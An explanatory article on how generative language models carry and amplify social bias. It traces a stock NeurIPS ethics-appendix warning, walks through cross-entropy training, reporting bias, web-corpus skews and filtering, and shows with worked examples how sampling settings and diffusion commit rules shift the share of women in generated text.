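# How generated text can perpetuate discrimination when it is read as objective truth

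## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT use generative text models, which are programs that learn statistical patterns from a large body of writing and use them to produce new text. Much of that writing comes from the web, where some groups of people are described often and favorably, and others rarely or with contempt. Researchers have warned that the generated text repeats these biases, and that readers who take it as a neutral account of the world can then discriminate against the people it describes.

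Campbell, Benton and colleagues (2022) give a short version of the warning in the ethics appendix that ends *A Continuous Time Framework for Discrete Denoising Models*, a mathematical paper that develops a new theory for one family of generative models. In a two-sentence passage that cites no one, they write that such models produce samples that "accurately reflect the statistics of their training dataset". They warn that if people interpret the samples "as an objective truth" without fully considering the biases in the original data, the samples "can perpetuate discrimination against minority groups".

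A *token* is a word or part of a word. A *generative text model* assigns probabilities to strings of tokens and produces new text by drawing strings according to those probabilities. Each piece of text drawn this way is a *sample*. Because the drawing involves chance, the same prompt can produce different samples, and a chatbot's answer is one of many the model could have produced.

An *autoregressive model*, the type behind ChatGPT, writes one token at a time from left to right. It treats the probability of a whole text as a product:

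P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of the next token given everything already written. A *diffusion language model* instead starts from a string of masks or random tokens and fills in the text over several steps, in varying order. Engineers train it by gradually corrupting real text until none of it remains and teaching the network to reverse the process. Campbell and colleagues work on diffusion, but their warning applies to either design, because both are trained to match the *training distribution*, the relative frequencies of words and statements in the text the model learned from.

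"Discrimination" also covers more than one kind of harm. *Representational harm* comes from the way a text portrays a group, for example by stereotyping it or leaving it out. *Allocative harm* is the loss of a job, medical care, money or another opportunity.

### The same words in a second paper

The passage reappeared two years later in *Diffusion of Thought*, in which Ye, Gong and colleagues (2024) taught diffusion models to solve problems through intermediate steps. In their appendix on broader impacts, they also write that samples "accurately reflect the statistics of their training datasets" and can "perpetuate discrimination against minority groups" if people read them as objective truth. Both groups also worry, in the preceding sentence on misinformation, about models "reducing the resources required to create realistic fake content". The later paper does not cite the earlier one.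 Ye and colleagues either took the passage from the earlier paper or drew on a text that both groups used, so the two papers are not independent findings.

Neither group tested the claim or asked readers what they believed after seeing a sample. Campbell and colleagues trained their models on artificial points on a grid, small pictures of objects from the CIFAR-10 collection, and about 6,000 melodies. They call the pictures and music less sensitive data, and they are concerned that later users might apply the method to images of people or to text from the internet. Ye and colleagues used text, but it consisted of multiplication, Boolean logic and school arithmetic, and they scored it for accuracy and speed.

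The later paper samples at a temperature of 0.5 to sharpen the output distribution, which is hard to reconcile with its own appendix. *Temperature* is a sampling setting, and values below 1 make likely options more likely and rare ones rarer. Samples drawn at 0.5 therefore generally won't reproduce the probabilities the model learned. Other researchers have since tested this gap directly.

Both papers include the passage because of a rule at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, where both appeared. For the 2020 meeting, NeurIPS required all authors to submit a statement on the ethical aspects and future consequences of their work. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) quotes the call for papers and notes how little guidance came with it. For 2021, the programme chairs replaced the separate statement with a compulsory checklist,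 described in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021). The checklist prompts authors to reflect on possible negative effects on society, and the chairs gave fairness as one example. Campbell and colleagues answered "yes" to its question about negative impacts and referred to their ethics appendix. The rules that governed the second paper (NeurIPS, 2024) did not require a section titled "broader impacts" but still instructed authors to consider the harm their work might do.

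Rules like these tend to produce stock sentences. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), an analysis of the first year's statements, found that many covered the same few well-established topics, such as fairness and privacy, and that authors wrote more about good effects than bad ones. The warning may still be right, but its presence in two appendices is weak evidence for it.

### Four links

Taken apart, the warning is a chain of four claims:

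1. Samples match the training data.
2. The training data misrepresent people.
3. Readers take samples as fact.
4. People come to harm as a result.

An invented case shows how the four claims fit together. Suppose a country has a minority called the Marlanders, and 15% of working Marlanders have farm jobs. Newspapers mostly write about them at harvest time, so 60% of the passages in a chatbot's training text that mention a Marlander's job describe farm work. So do 60% of the chatbot's answers that mention one. A manager hiring a bookkeeper asks the chatbot what a typical Marlander is like. It describes a cheerful fruit picker with little schooling. She believes the description and moves a Marlander's application to the bottom of the pile. All four claims hold in this case. The applicant has suffered allocative harm, and the description does representational harm to Marlanders in general.

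With the rest of the example unchanged, the chatbot might mention farm work in 95 answers out of 100, because the question asks for the typical case and the most common job displaces the others. Or it might mention it in 5, because its developers trained it to avoid such generalisations. The samples no longer match the data in either case, but the manager's picture gets worse in the first and better in the second. So evidence against the first claim does not by itself count against the conclusion.

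Suppose instead that 60% of working Marlanders have farm jobs. The training text then has the frequency right, but the manager still knows nothing about the applicant himself. Whether she wrongs him by judging him by the average is a question for ethics and law. The manager might also recognise the fruit picker as a newspaper cliché and ignore it. Or she might believe the whole answer without harming the applicant, because her firm hides names and ranks candidates by a bookkeeping test. A Marlander who read the same answer could still find it demeaning.

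The first paper describes the match between samples and data more carefully in its body than in its appendix. Campbell and colleagues prove an upper limit on the mismatch for their method, measured as *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions. The limit is the sum of three errors. The first arises because the network learns to reverse the corruption only approximately. The second comes from a shortcut that changes many positions at once instead of one at a time, and it shrinks to zero as the steps get smaller. The third arises because generation starts from pure noise, which only approximates fully corrupted data.

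The researchers do not expect the limit to be tight and call it impractical to compute. In their grid experiment, they could measure a mismatch directly. Even when they simulated the process without the shortcut, the samples remained some distance from the training data, which they attributed to imperfections in what the model had learned.

The size of that distance matters a good deal for minorities. Even at a total variation distance of 0.05, a group that makes up 4% of the data can be missing entirely from the samples. "Accurately reflect" can therefore be a fair description of the samples as a whole but quite wrong about the people the warning concerns.

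*Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) gives a reason to expect this pattern. ("MADness" is the decay of models that learn from their own output.) A dataset with few examples of a minority may accurately reflect that minority's share of the population. A model trained on it will still tend to capture the majority more accurately, because it has seen more examples of the majority. According to the paper, standard training in practice represents minority classes far worse than their rarity alone would suggest. In this case the samples are inaccurate even though the data are accurate, which is the reverse of what the two appendices describe.

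### Earlier versions of the idea

People who built image models had been making similar points for some years. *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (2019) observed that generative models easily pick up a dataset's bias and can amplify it by generating more biased data. In *A Note on Data Biases in Generative Models*, Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) wrote that the predictions of machine-learning systems are "first of all, truths about the data" and not necessarily truths about the world. They credit the idea to Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros's 2011 work on dataset bias.

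They made it visible by training a model to separate an image's content from the marks of its dataset, then rendering that content as it would look in a different dataset. When they moved faces from FFHQ, a fairly varied collection, to CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity photographs, hair and skin became less varied, make-up increased, wrinkles faded and the range of ages narrowed. Since one model produced both versions, the choice of dataset is the obvious explanation, though they caution that their method does not always reconstruct a face exactly.

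Esser and colleagues also anticipated the warning about readers. They write that it is tempting to think machines are less prone to prejudice than people, and that someone with an agenda could hide it behind "a cloak of objectivity". But they don't blame the data for everything. They point out that their own training method can assign too much probability to the gaps between real examples, which pulls the output towards averaged faces. Both of the later appendices omit this qualification.

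In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, published a year before the Campbell paper, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) trace each step by which training data leads to discrimination in text. They argue that web text over-represents dominant viewpoints, and that the skew grows at each stage of collection. Internet users are younger than the general population and more often live in rich countries. OpenAI gathered the training text for GPT-2, an early model, by following links posted on the forum Reddit. A 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that 8.8% to 15% were women or girls. Harassment and uneven moderation then drive away some of the people from under-represented groups who do take part.

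Filtering can also remove some groups' writing from the training data. The makers of one widely used dataset discarded every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex. Bender and colleagues argue that this also removed online spaces that LGBTQ people had built for themselves. They conclude that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in the English training data than in the general population. They infer this from who writes and whose pages survive filtering, and don't compare a count of such views in the data with a survey of the public. The figures make a skew very likely but don't show how large it is.

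Their account of what follows differs from the later two-sentence version in two important ways. They expect models to amplify the biases in the data, where Campbell and colleagues expect models to reproduce the data faithfully. The earlier account also doesn't require readers to regard the text as objective truth. On that account, people are disposed to treat fluent language as what some accountable speaker means, whether or not a speaker exists. Readers may then pick up a stereotype, or have one they already hold reinforced, and go on to discriminate without being aware of it. Celeste Kidd and Abeba Birhane later examined how such text shapes belief.

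Some of the harms that Bender and colleagues list can occur even if no reader believes the text. A stereotype can hurt a member of the group it describes even when she knows it is false. When a company builds a language model into a system that sorts or classifies text, the model's bias can affect decisions about people who never see the output and have no easy way to find out that it did. Proof that readers distrust chatbots would weaken the warning as Campbell and colleagues phrased it, but these systems could still cause harm.

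## How do the statistics of training text get into a model?

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its *parameters*. Before training these numbers are random, and so is the text. To train an autoregressive model, engineers repeat four steps a great many times:

1. They feed the model a stretch of real text and hide the next token.
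2. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
3. A program looks up the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, and takes minus its logarithm as the *loss*. A probability of 80% costs 0.22, one of 20% costs 1.61 and one of 1% costs 4.61.
4. The program shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Nothing in these steps checks whether the text is true or fair.

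An invented example, which later sections continue, shows where this leads. In some country 30% of managers are women. In the country's newspapers, websites and books, however, only 20% of the mentions that reveal a manager's gender are female. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that all of these mentions read "The manager said that" followed by "he" or "she". Write p for the frequencies in the text and q for the model's probabilities. The average loss is then the *cross-entropy*:

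H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x) = −0.2 log q(she) − 0.8 log q(he)

| Model's probability of "she" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.640 |
| 20% (share in the text) | 0.500 |
| 30% (share in the country) | 0.526 |
| 50% | 0.693 |

The lowest loss is at 20%, and this is no accident of the numbers. Adding and subtracting Σ p log p splits the cross-entropy in two:

H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The *entropy* of the text, H(p) = −Σ p log p, measures how unpredictable the text is. It is 0.500 here, and no change to the model can reduce it. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), is the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities. It can't be negative, because log t is never larger than t − 1, so −KL = Σ p log(q/p) is at most Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σq − Σp = 0, with equality only if q equals p everywhere. The loss is therefore lowest exactly when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies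 in the text.

So if the model started with the true figure of 30%, training would move it down to 20%, because a perfectly trained model reproduces the proportions in its text even when they are wrong for the country.

The match holds separately for each context, or stretch of preceding text. If the same newspapers also print "the labour survey puts the share of women among managers at 30%", a perfect model completes that sentence correctly and still writes "he" four times out of five in its stories. A model can therefore give the right statistic when asked for it but still present a skewed picture in other text.

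### What happens to small groups

A model accurately reproduces the frequencies in its training text only if there is enough text for those frequencies to be stable, the network has enough capacity to represent them, and training runs long enough for the network to learn them. All three conditions are most likely to fail for people who rarely appear in the text.

The first factor is how much of the training text is about a group. If a trait comes up in 20% of what people write about a group, but the training text has only five passages about that group, all five will omit the trait about a third of the time. Most long contexts also occur only once, so the model has to estimate their continuations from similar contexts. For a rarely mentioned group, those similar contexts are mostly about other people, so the model may predict what is usual for them instead.

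Capacity matters because the loss is an average over all predictions. Suppose one prediction in 100,000 concerns a small minority, and the model's probabilities there are bad enough to add 0.5 to the loss on that prediction. Correcting them lowers the average by 0.000005. An improvement of 0.0005 on something a thousand times as common lowers it by the same amount. When a network has limited capacity, getting the minority right therefore does little to reduce the average loss, and a low average is almost no evidence that the model got it right. Common patterns also account for far more of the adjustments during training, so rare ones tend to be learned less well if training stops early.

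Masked diffusion training has the same target. If a mask covers the pronoun in the manager sentence, the network's best prediction is still 20% "she". Campbell and colleagues train their diffusion models by minimising an upper bound on the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log q over whole examples. The same three conditions apply, so small groups face the same problems.

### Why writing differs from the world

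People do not write things down in proportion to how often they happen. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, named this *reporting bias* and measured it in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" occurs 2.8 million times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" is 15 times as frequent as "was on time". Plane crashes get more than twice as many mentions as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006.

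They offer two main reasons. Speakers leave out what their listeners already know, so they mention "a man with one leg" but hardly ever a man with two. Speakers also talk about what interests people, whether or not it is common. This second habit also explains a mistake by Cyc, a large hand-built collection of facts. According to Douglas Lenat, who led the project, Cyc once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone in its records from that time was.

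These habits can have opposite effects on how often a group of people is mentioned. A woman who runs a steelworks may get a newspaper profile because she is unusual, which raises the female share of mentions. But if newspapers write mostly about the heads of the largest firms, and those are mostly men, the share falls. In the invented country the second effect is stronger. A female manager gets, on average, 58 mentions for every 100 that a male manager gets, so women make up 30% of managers but 20% of mentions. Reporting bias is a good reason to expect a distortion, but finding its direction requires counting.

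Models pick up some of this bias, though less than a simple count of neighbouring words would suggest. Researchers have tested this mostly on the colours of objects, where the truth is easy to establish. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) describes a test that used colour judgements collected directly from people, because colours extracted from Wikipedia would have the same bias. On all but one measure, the colours mentioned in text agreed less with people's judgements for objects that come in a single colour than for those that come in several. This fits the theory, since people have little reason to write that a banana is yellow.

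Earlier work had found that small models such as GPT-2 amplify reporting bias. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked much larger models, including GPT-3 and PaLM, for the typical colours of objects, and concluded that very large models can overcome some of this bias. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) similarly concludes from previous studies of world knowledge that models overcome reporting bias to some extent but still reflect their training text.

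The training objective allows for this because text contains indirect evidence of obvious facts. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs. A large model can combine many such clues when asked what is typical. It's less clear that this helps with people, because asking directly about colours is more like asking for the labour statistic than asking for a story about a manager.

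### Who writes, and about whom

Bender and colleagues described skews in who uses the web, and these also appear in finished datasets. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a collection of 365 million English web pages that Google researchers built to train a model called T5. In a sample of 175,000 addresses, servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the pages. India, with one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, had 3.4% as many as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03% as many. A server's location is a rough guide to an author's, since many sites rent space abroad, but foreign hosting is unlikely to account fully for gaps this large.

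Much of what a corpus contains about a group may also come from people outside that group. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open training corpora for African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Excluding one corpus of strictly educational pages, a classifier found it in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents. Even these shares may be too high, because when three native speakers read a sample from C4, they found features of the variety in fewer than half of the texts the classifier had picked out. Many of the others were lists of search terms or the names of rappers.

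The three readers then judged the C4 texts that did have such features and thought 51% were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of these did not look human-written, and others came from company accounts on social media or from forum users exaggerating the dialect. About 12% of the documents the classifier had picked out of C4 shared long word sequences with hip hop lyrics. A model that matches this material perfectly would reproduce an imitation of how Black Americans talk.

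The readers also judged 24.5% of the texts to reinforce stereotypes. That figure is much less reliable, because they agreed with one another on this question no more often than chance. They agreed substantially on whether the writer was a native speaker.

A research brief from IEAI, an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, argues that the people who write and publish training texts need scrutiny because they are the ultimate source of a model's biased associations. This argument leaves out the engineers who decide which texts to exclude from the training data.

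### What filters remove

Raw web text is full of spam, pornography and abuse, so engineers filter it before training. Their choices change p, the frequencies that the model will match.

Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the C4 dataset without the list of forbidden words that Bender and colleagues had criticised, then compared the two versions. They estimated each page's dialect with a statistical model trained on tweets and census data. The list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic Americans, but only 6.2% of those in English associated with white Americans. Mentions of sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than mentions of any other kind of identity.

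The list was meant to remove obscene pages, and some groups' pages may have been removed more often partly because they contain more of the listed words. When the researchers read 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", most were sexual or offensive. But 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither, and several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Across all topics, only 31% of removed pages fell into clusters of largely sexual content. The rest included pages on medicine, science and law.

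Deas and colleagues found that the word list also had a benefit, since the version of C4 without it had higher rates of texts that their readers considered stereotyped or unfit for a model to generate. They also tested 16 newer automatic filters, which score text for language, toxicity or quality, and 13 of them were more likely to discard African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. Even so, most of the shortage probably existed before filtering. Without the word list, the classifier still assigned only 0.11% of C4's pages to African American Language, compared with 0.07% with it.

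The most recent audit suggests that old word lists do more harm than newer classifiers. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters over sentences from Common Crawl, the public web archive from which C4 was also made, and examined those that at least one filter flagged. Among these, the sexual word list used for C4 flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people (people who are not transgender). It flagged 61.4% of sentences that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. It also flagged 99.3% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, while a toxicity classifier flagged 8.1% of the same sentences and a hate-speech classifier 0.4%. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones. Because every sentence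 examined had already been flagged by some filter, the percentages are useful for comparing groups but greatly overstate how much text about each group is removed.

Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. Stranisci and colleagues had picked many of these sentences because the filters disagreed on them. A filter is most likely to be wrong on such sentences, so the figure probably overstates the error rate.

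Filters can also leave harmful text in the training data. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reports on a quality filter that removed 45% of all sentences but only 30.7% of those that harm filters had flagged.

### Tracing a stereotype back to counts

Researchers need a model's training text to check how much of its behaviour comes from that text, but most companies keep theirs secret. The main exception is OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data along with the models. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that finds, within seconds, every stretch of an OLMo model's answer that occurs word for word in the trillions of tokens of training data. This helps trace a copied phrase, but a stereotype comes from how often patterns occur across many documents, so no single source accounts for it.

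Dodge and colleagues made an early comparison between word frequencies in training text and a model's choices. They asked a model built on T5, which was trained on C4, to answer 294,000 questions that forced a choice between two ethnicities, such as whether an Arab or a Jewish woman was the bad driver. "Jewish" was among the ethnicities the model treated most favourably, and "Arab" was among those it treated least favourably. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap shrank to 4.5 points in articles from the *New York Times* and vanished in those from Al Jazeera, so its size depends on which publications a corpus includes. The researchers say they have not shown that the counts caused the model's choices.

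Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) made a much larger comparison in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, covering 220 occupations. For each occupation, they retrieved 100,000 documents from Dolma, the three-trillion-token corpus used to train the first OLMo model, and counted words such as "she", "uncle" or "husband" that occurred in the same sentence as the occupation. They also wrote 23 prompts per occupation, such as "On a typical day, the plumber", and collected 50 of the model's continuations of each prompt under each of four sampling settings. Doing the same with two post-trained versions of the model brought the total to over three million texts.

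In the corpus, only 28 of the 220 occupations occurred more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%. Women's share was also generally lower than in US labour statistics, as in the invented country. The original model, before any post-training, followed the corpus closely under every prompt and sampling setting, so occupations with a low female share in the text also had a low female share in the output.

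However, the levels did not match exactly. The original model's female share was on average 8.5 percentage points below the corpus. It was 15.7 points below for farming, fishing and forestry, but 2.7 points above for cleaning jobs. The counting method may explain part of the difference. Thaler and colleagues discarded generated texts that contained words for both genders, but describe no such rule for the corpus. Without one, a sentence about a male farmer and his wife would move the corpus figure towards an even split and leave the output figure unchanged, so the ranking of occupations is a more reliable finding than the gaps in level.

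It is still a correlation. Text about nurses differs from text about welders in many ways besides its pronouns, and any of these could shape what the model writes. A stronger test would be to train two models on corpora that differ only in their pronoun counts.

A study of a newer model shows why simple counts can mislead. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked OLMo 3 for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating their gender. In a wider check of 84 occupations, the model, even before post-training, nearly always made the worker female at a higher rate than women's share of the occupation in US labour statistics. Thaler and colleagues found the opposite for its predecessor. The first stage of post-training, on about 2.1 million example requests and answers, then multiplied the odds of a female character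 by 2.3.

The example answers used in post-training don't contain an obvious cause of the change. Female words outnumber male ones by only 7.7%, and most of the 15 occupations appear mainly with men. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that the surplus of female words is too small to explain the change. They counted words only in these examples, so the cause may lie in the far larger corpus used earlier in training. The total may also be the wrong measure. Training matches frequencies context by context, so a few thousand short stories with heroines could affect the response to a story request more than millions of pronouns in other kinds of text.

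## How does the sampling method change who appears in the text?

A trained model only supplies probabilities. A separate program, the *sampler*, uses them to pick the tokens that a reader sees. Changing the sampler's settings can change how often a group of people appears in the text, even when the model stays the same.

In the invented country from the previous section, women are 30% of managers but only 20% of the managers in newspapers, websites and books. A perfectly trained model therefore gives "she" a probability of 20% after "The manager said that". The sampler then determines how many of the managers in the generated text are women.

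### Temperature, top-p and greedy choice

The simplest sampler draws each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) describes this procedure, which is usually called *ancestral sampling*. An autoregressive model sampled this way produces each text as often as its probabilities imply, so over many samples, 20% of the managers are women. Small batches vary by chance. A batch of 20 sentences has four women on average, but about 1% of such batches have none.

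*Temperature*, written T, changes the probabilities before the draw. The sampler raises each one to the power 1/T and then divides by the total, so that they add up to 1 again:

p_T(x) = p(x)^(1/T) / Σ p(y)^(1/T)

Sampling at temperature T raises the odds between two options to the power 1/T. The odds of "he" against "she" for a manager are 4 to 1. At T = 0.5, the setting Ye and colleagues used, they become 16 to 1, and the female share falls from 20% to about 6%. As T approaches zero, the sampler always takes the most likely token, which is called *greedy* choice, and no female managers appear.

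| Temperature | Share of "she" |
|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 0% |
| 0.3 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 6% |
| 0.7 | 12% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 28% |
| 2 | 33% |

A temperature of about 1.64 would give the country's true figure of 30%, but only by coincidence. Temperatures above 1 make every unlikely token more likely, including those that make a sentence nonsensical.

*Top-p* sampling removes unlikely tokens altogether. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) defines it as ranking the tokens by probability, keeping the smallest set from the top whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescaling the probabilities of the tokens kept. If "he" has a probability of 80%, "she" is kept at p = 0.9 but removed at p = 0.8, because "he" then reaches the threshold alone. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) points out that top-p can remove a word with a probability of up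 to 1 − p because likelier words already add up to p. After "My name", the early model GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 96%, so a top-p of 0.95 removes "was", even though it is also good English.

The order in which the sampler applies temperature and top-p also matters. With a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.9, applying top-p first leaves the female share at 6%. If the sampler applies temperature first, the probability of "he" rises to 94%. That alone exceeds the 0.9 threshold, so the sampler excludes every other word and the female share falls to zero.

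Low temperatures favour the most likely token, which may not belong to the most likely group. Suppose a model continues "The manager's name was" with one man's name at 40% and six women's names at 10% each. Ancestral sampling makes 60% of these managers women. A temperature of 0.5 lowers this to 27%, and greedy decoding makes every manager a man.

### Measurements on autoregressive models

All these calculations assume that the model gives both options a sizeable probability. In practice, temperature often has a smaller effect than they predict, and sometimes the opposite effect.

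Che, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, asked for short stories and fictional biographies about people in 60 occupations, using three prompts for each, or 180 in all. They mainly studied diffusion models but included an autoregressive model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for comparison. With ancestral sampling, 78.6% of its stories had a female main character, and greedy choice raised this only to 81.7%. If every prompt had started at 78.6%, greedy choice would have produced only women. So either the model was already close to certain on most prompts, or rises in some occupations cancelled falls in others. The average over all occupations doesn't show which.

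Other tests give mixed results. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) reports that the pronouns chosen by the model GPT-OSS-20B shifted modestly between temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7. When nothing in the prompt hinted at a gender, its choices followed cultural stereotypes less closely at the higher temperature, as the formula would suggest. *SPAGBias* (2026), which tests whether models associate places with men or women, found that temperature had little effect on most models. It also describes cases where a model gives "man" and "woman" almost the same probability and a low temperature widens the gap.

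*Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that average agreement with biased statements in a Nepali test rose from 0.36 to 0.43 as the sampling temperature increased from 0 to 1. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that no single temperature minimised bias in all four models it tested. One of them, codechat-bison, was least biased at 0.2.

These results are compatible if lower temperatures make the most likely answer even more likely. When that answer is a stereotype, lowering the temperature produces more stereotypes, but when post-training has made disagreement the most likely answer, raising the temperature produces more biased answers.

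### How diffusion samplers favour the majority

In a diffusion language model, the sampler also determines the order in which the blanks are filled. Che and colleagues studied two small open models, LLaDA and Dream, with 8 and 7 billion parameters. Both start from a row of masks, and at each step the sampler does three things:

1. It draws a proposed token for every masked position.
2. It gives each position a score.
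3. It writes the proposals at the best-scoring positions into the text for good and discards the others.

Scoring and selection together form the *commit rule*. LLaDA's default rule scores a position by the probability of the token just drawn there. In the managers example, if the sampler draws "he" for a masked pronoun, the position scores 0.8 and the word will probably stay. If it draws "she", the position scores only 0.2 and other positions score higher, so the sampler discards the word and draws again at the next step, most likely getting "he".

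Che and colleagues call a rule *peeking* if a position's score depends on which token the sampler drew. An *identity-blind* rule scores the position by its highest token probability, whichever token was drawn. In one real LLaDA step, the position where the sampler had drawn "She" ranked 25th of 28 under peeking and 3rd under the identity-blind rule. Switching from one rule to the other means changing one line of code.

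The effect on the odds has a simple form:

Pr(he) / Pr(she) = [q(he) / q(she)] × Γ, where Γ = Σ Sₜaₜ(he) / Σ Sₜaₜ(she)

Here q is the probability of drawing a word after any temperature adjustment, Sₜ is the probability that the position is still masked at step t, and aₜ is the probability that the sampler keeps a word drawn at that step. The sampler writes "he" at step t if the position is still masked and it draws "he" and keeps it, which has probability Sₜ × q(he) × aₜ(he). Summing this over all steps and dividing by the same sum for "she" gives the formula.

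The sampler keeps both words equally often under an identity-blind rule, so Γ is 1. Under peeking, it keeps the likelier word at least as often as the other, so Γ is 1 or more. The proof assumes that words elsewhere in the text don't affect q or a, but in real text they often do.

Che and colleagues measured a Γ of about 2.3 for LLaDA. An option with a probability of 40% starts with odds of 1.5 to 1 against it. Multiplying those odds by 2.3 raises them to about 3.5 to 1, which lowers the option's share to 22%. The invented country's share of female managers would drop from 20% to 10% even at a temperature of 1. The estimate for Dream's peeking rule is about 50, with a margin of error from 21 to 185. Dream's score uses probabilities that the temperature has already sharpened, so a minority word has very little chance of being kept.

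### What happened to the stories

The researchers measured the model's own probability of a female character so they could separate the sampler's effect from the model's. They gave the network a completely masked text, found the position where a gendered pronoun was most likely, and compared the probabilities of female and male pronouns there. They checked this measure by generating 120 stories for each of 60 prompts with a slow method that should match the model's probabilities, using a temperature of 1, no truncation, one token per step and no peeking. The two measures ranked the occupations almost identically, with correlations of 0.97 for LLaDA and 0.95 for Dream.

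The models' probabilities already followed occupational stereotypes. Their correlation with women's share of each occupation in US labour statistics was 0.80 for LLaDA and 0.76 for Dream. The main experiment measured what the samplers added.

With each sampler, the researchers generated 20 stories from each of the 180 prompts, at a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.9, with two tokens per step. Another language model labelled the main character's gender in each story. It was right on 98.5% of a varied set of 200 stories that the researchers also labelled by hand.

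Each sampler is summarised by a slope, the power to which it raises the odds of a female character. A slope of 1 reproduces the model's probabilities. A slope above 1 makes mostly female occupations more female and mostly male ones more male. In the managers example, a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, so its slope is 2.

| Sampler | Slope, LLaDA | Slope, Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 2.17 | 3.48 |
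| Peeking | 1.80 | 2.97 |
| Identity-blind | 1.53 | 2.33 |
| Random order | 1.49 | 2.16 |

Peeking therefore accounts for only about a third of LLaDA's excess over 1. The rest remains under the identity-blind rule, which still uses the low temperature and the truncation. The gap between the two rules persisted when a second language model labelled the stories. It shrank when a program labelled them by counting pronouns, and for LLaDA it was then too small to distinguish from chance. But the program was right on only 23% of the stories where it and the main labeller disagreed.

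LLaDA gives a female manager a probability of 66%, but its default sampler wrote a female manager in only 21% of stories. Peeking alone can't explain this reversal, because it favours the majority gender, which here was female.

The rest of the explanation is the order in which the sampler writes words. LLaDA's sampler fills in the positions with the highest probabilities first. *A Tale of Two Temperatures* (2026) explains that such samplers systematically delay "fork" tokens, the uncertain ones that send a text in different directions. By the time the sampler writes the first pronoun, the surrounding words have often determined the character's gender, and in these stories they tended to favour a man. Once "he" is more likely, peeking makes the sampler less likely to choose "she".

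Che and colleagues tested this by stopping LLaDA just before it wrote the first gendered word and finishing every story in random order. They used prompts where the model's probability of a woman was between 40% and 60%. Men were 69% of the main characters when the sampler had written the opening words in order of confidence, and 49% when it had written them in random order. This is good evidence that the order causes LLaDA's shift towards men, though the size of the 19-point difference is uncertain (7 to 29). Dream shifted towards men even in random order, so its shift needs another explanation.

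The manager is an extreme case, and the figure comes from at most 60 stories. The line the researchers fitted to all the prompts predicts that an occupation with a probability of 66% will end up at about 60%. On the evenly balanced prompts, the share of women written by LLaDA's default sampler was about 14 percentage points below half.

### Faster writing, more men

Diffusion models appeal to developers partly because they can write several tokens at once, but doing so strengthens the shift toward male characters. On balanced prompts, the male share of LLaDA's characters rose from 55% with one token per step to 80% with four. Dream's rose from 67% with two tokens per step to 80% with four.

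When a sampler writes several tokens in the same step, it chooses each one independently of the others. If it fills both blanks in "The manager said that ___ liked ___ job" at once, and each blank has a 20% chance of getting a female pronoun, 32% of the sentences will mix "she" with "his" or "he" with "her". Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?*, isolated this kind of error by replacing the neural network with a calculation that gives the exact probabilities. Samplers that used few steps still produced the wrong distribution, so better training can't remove the error. It disappeared only as the number of steps approached the number of tokens.

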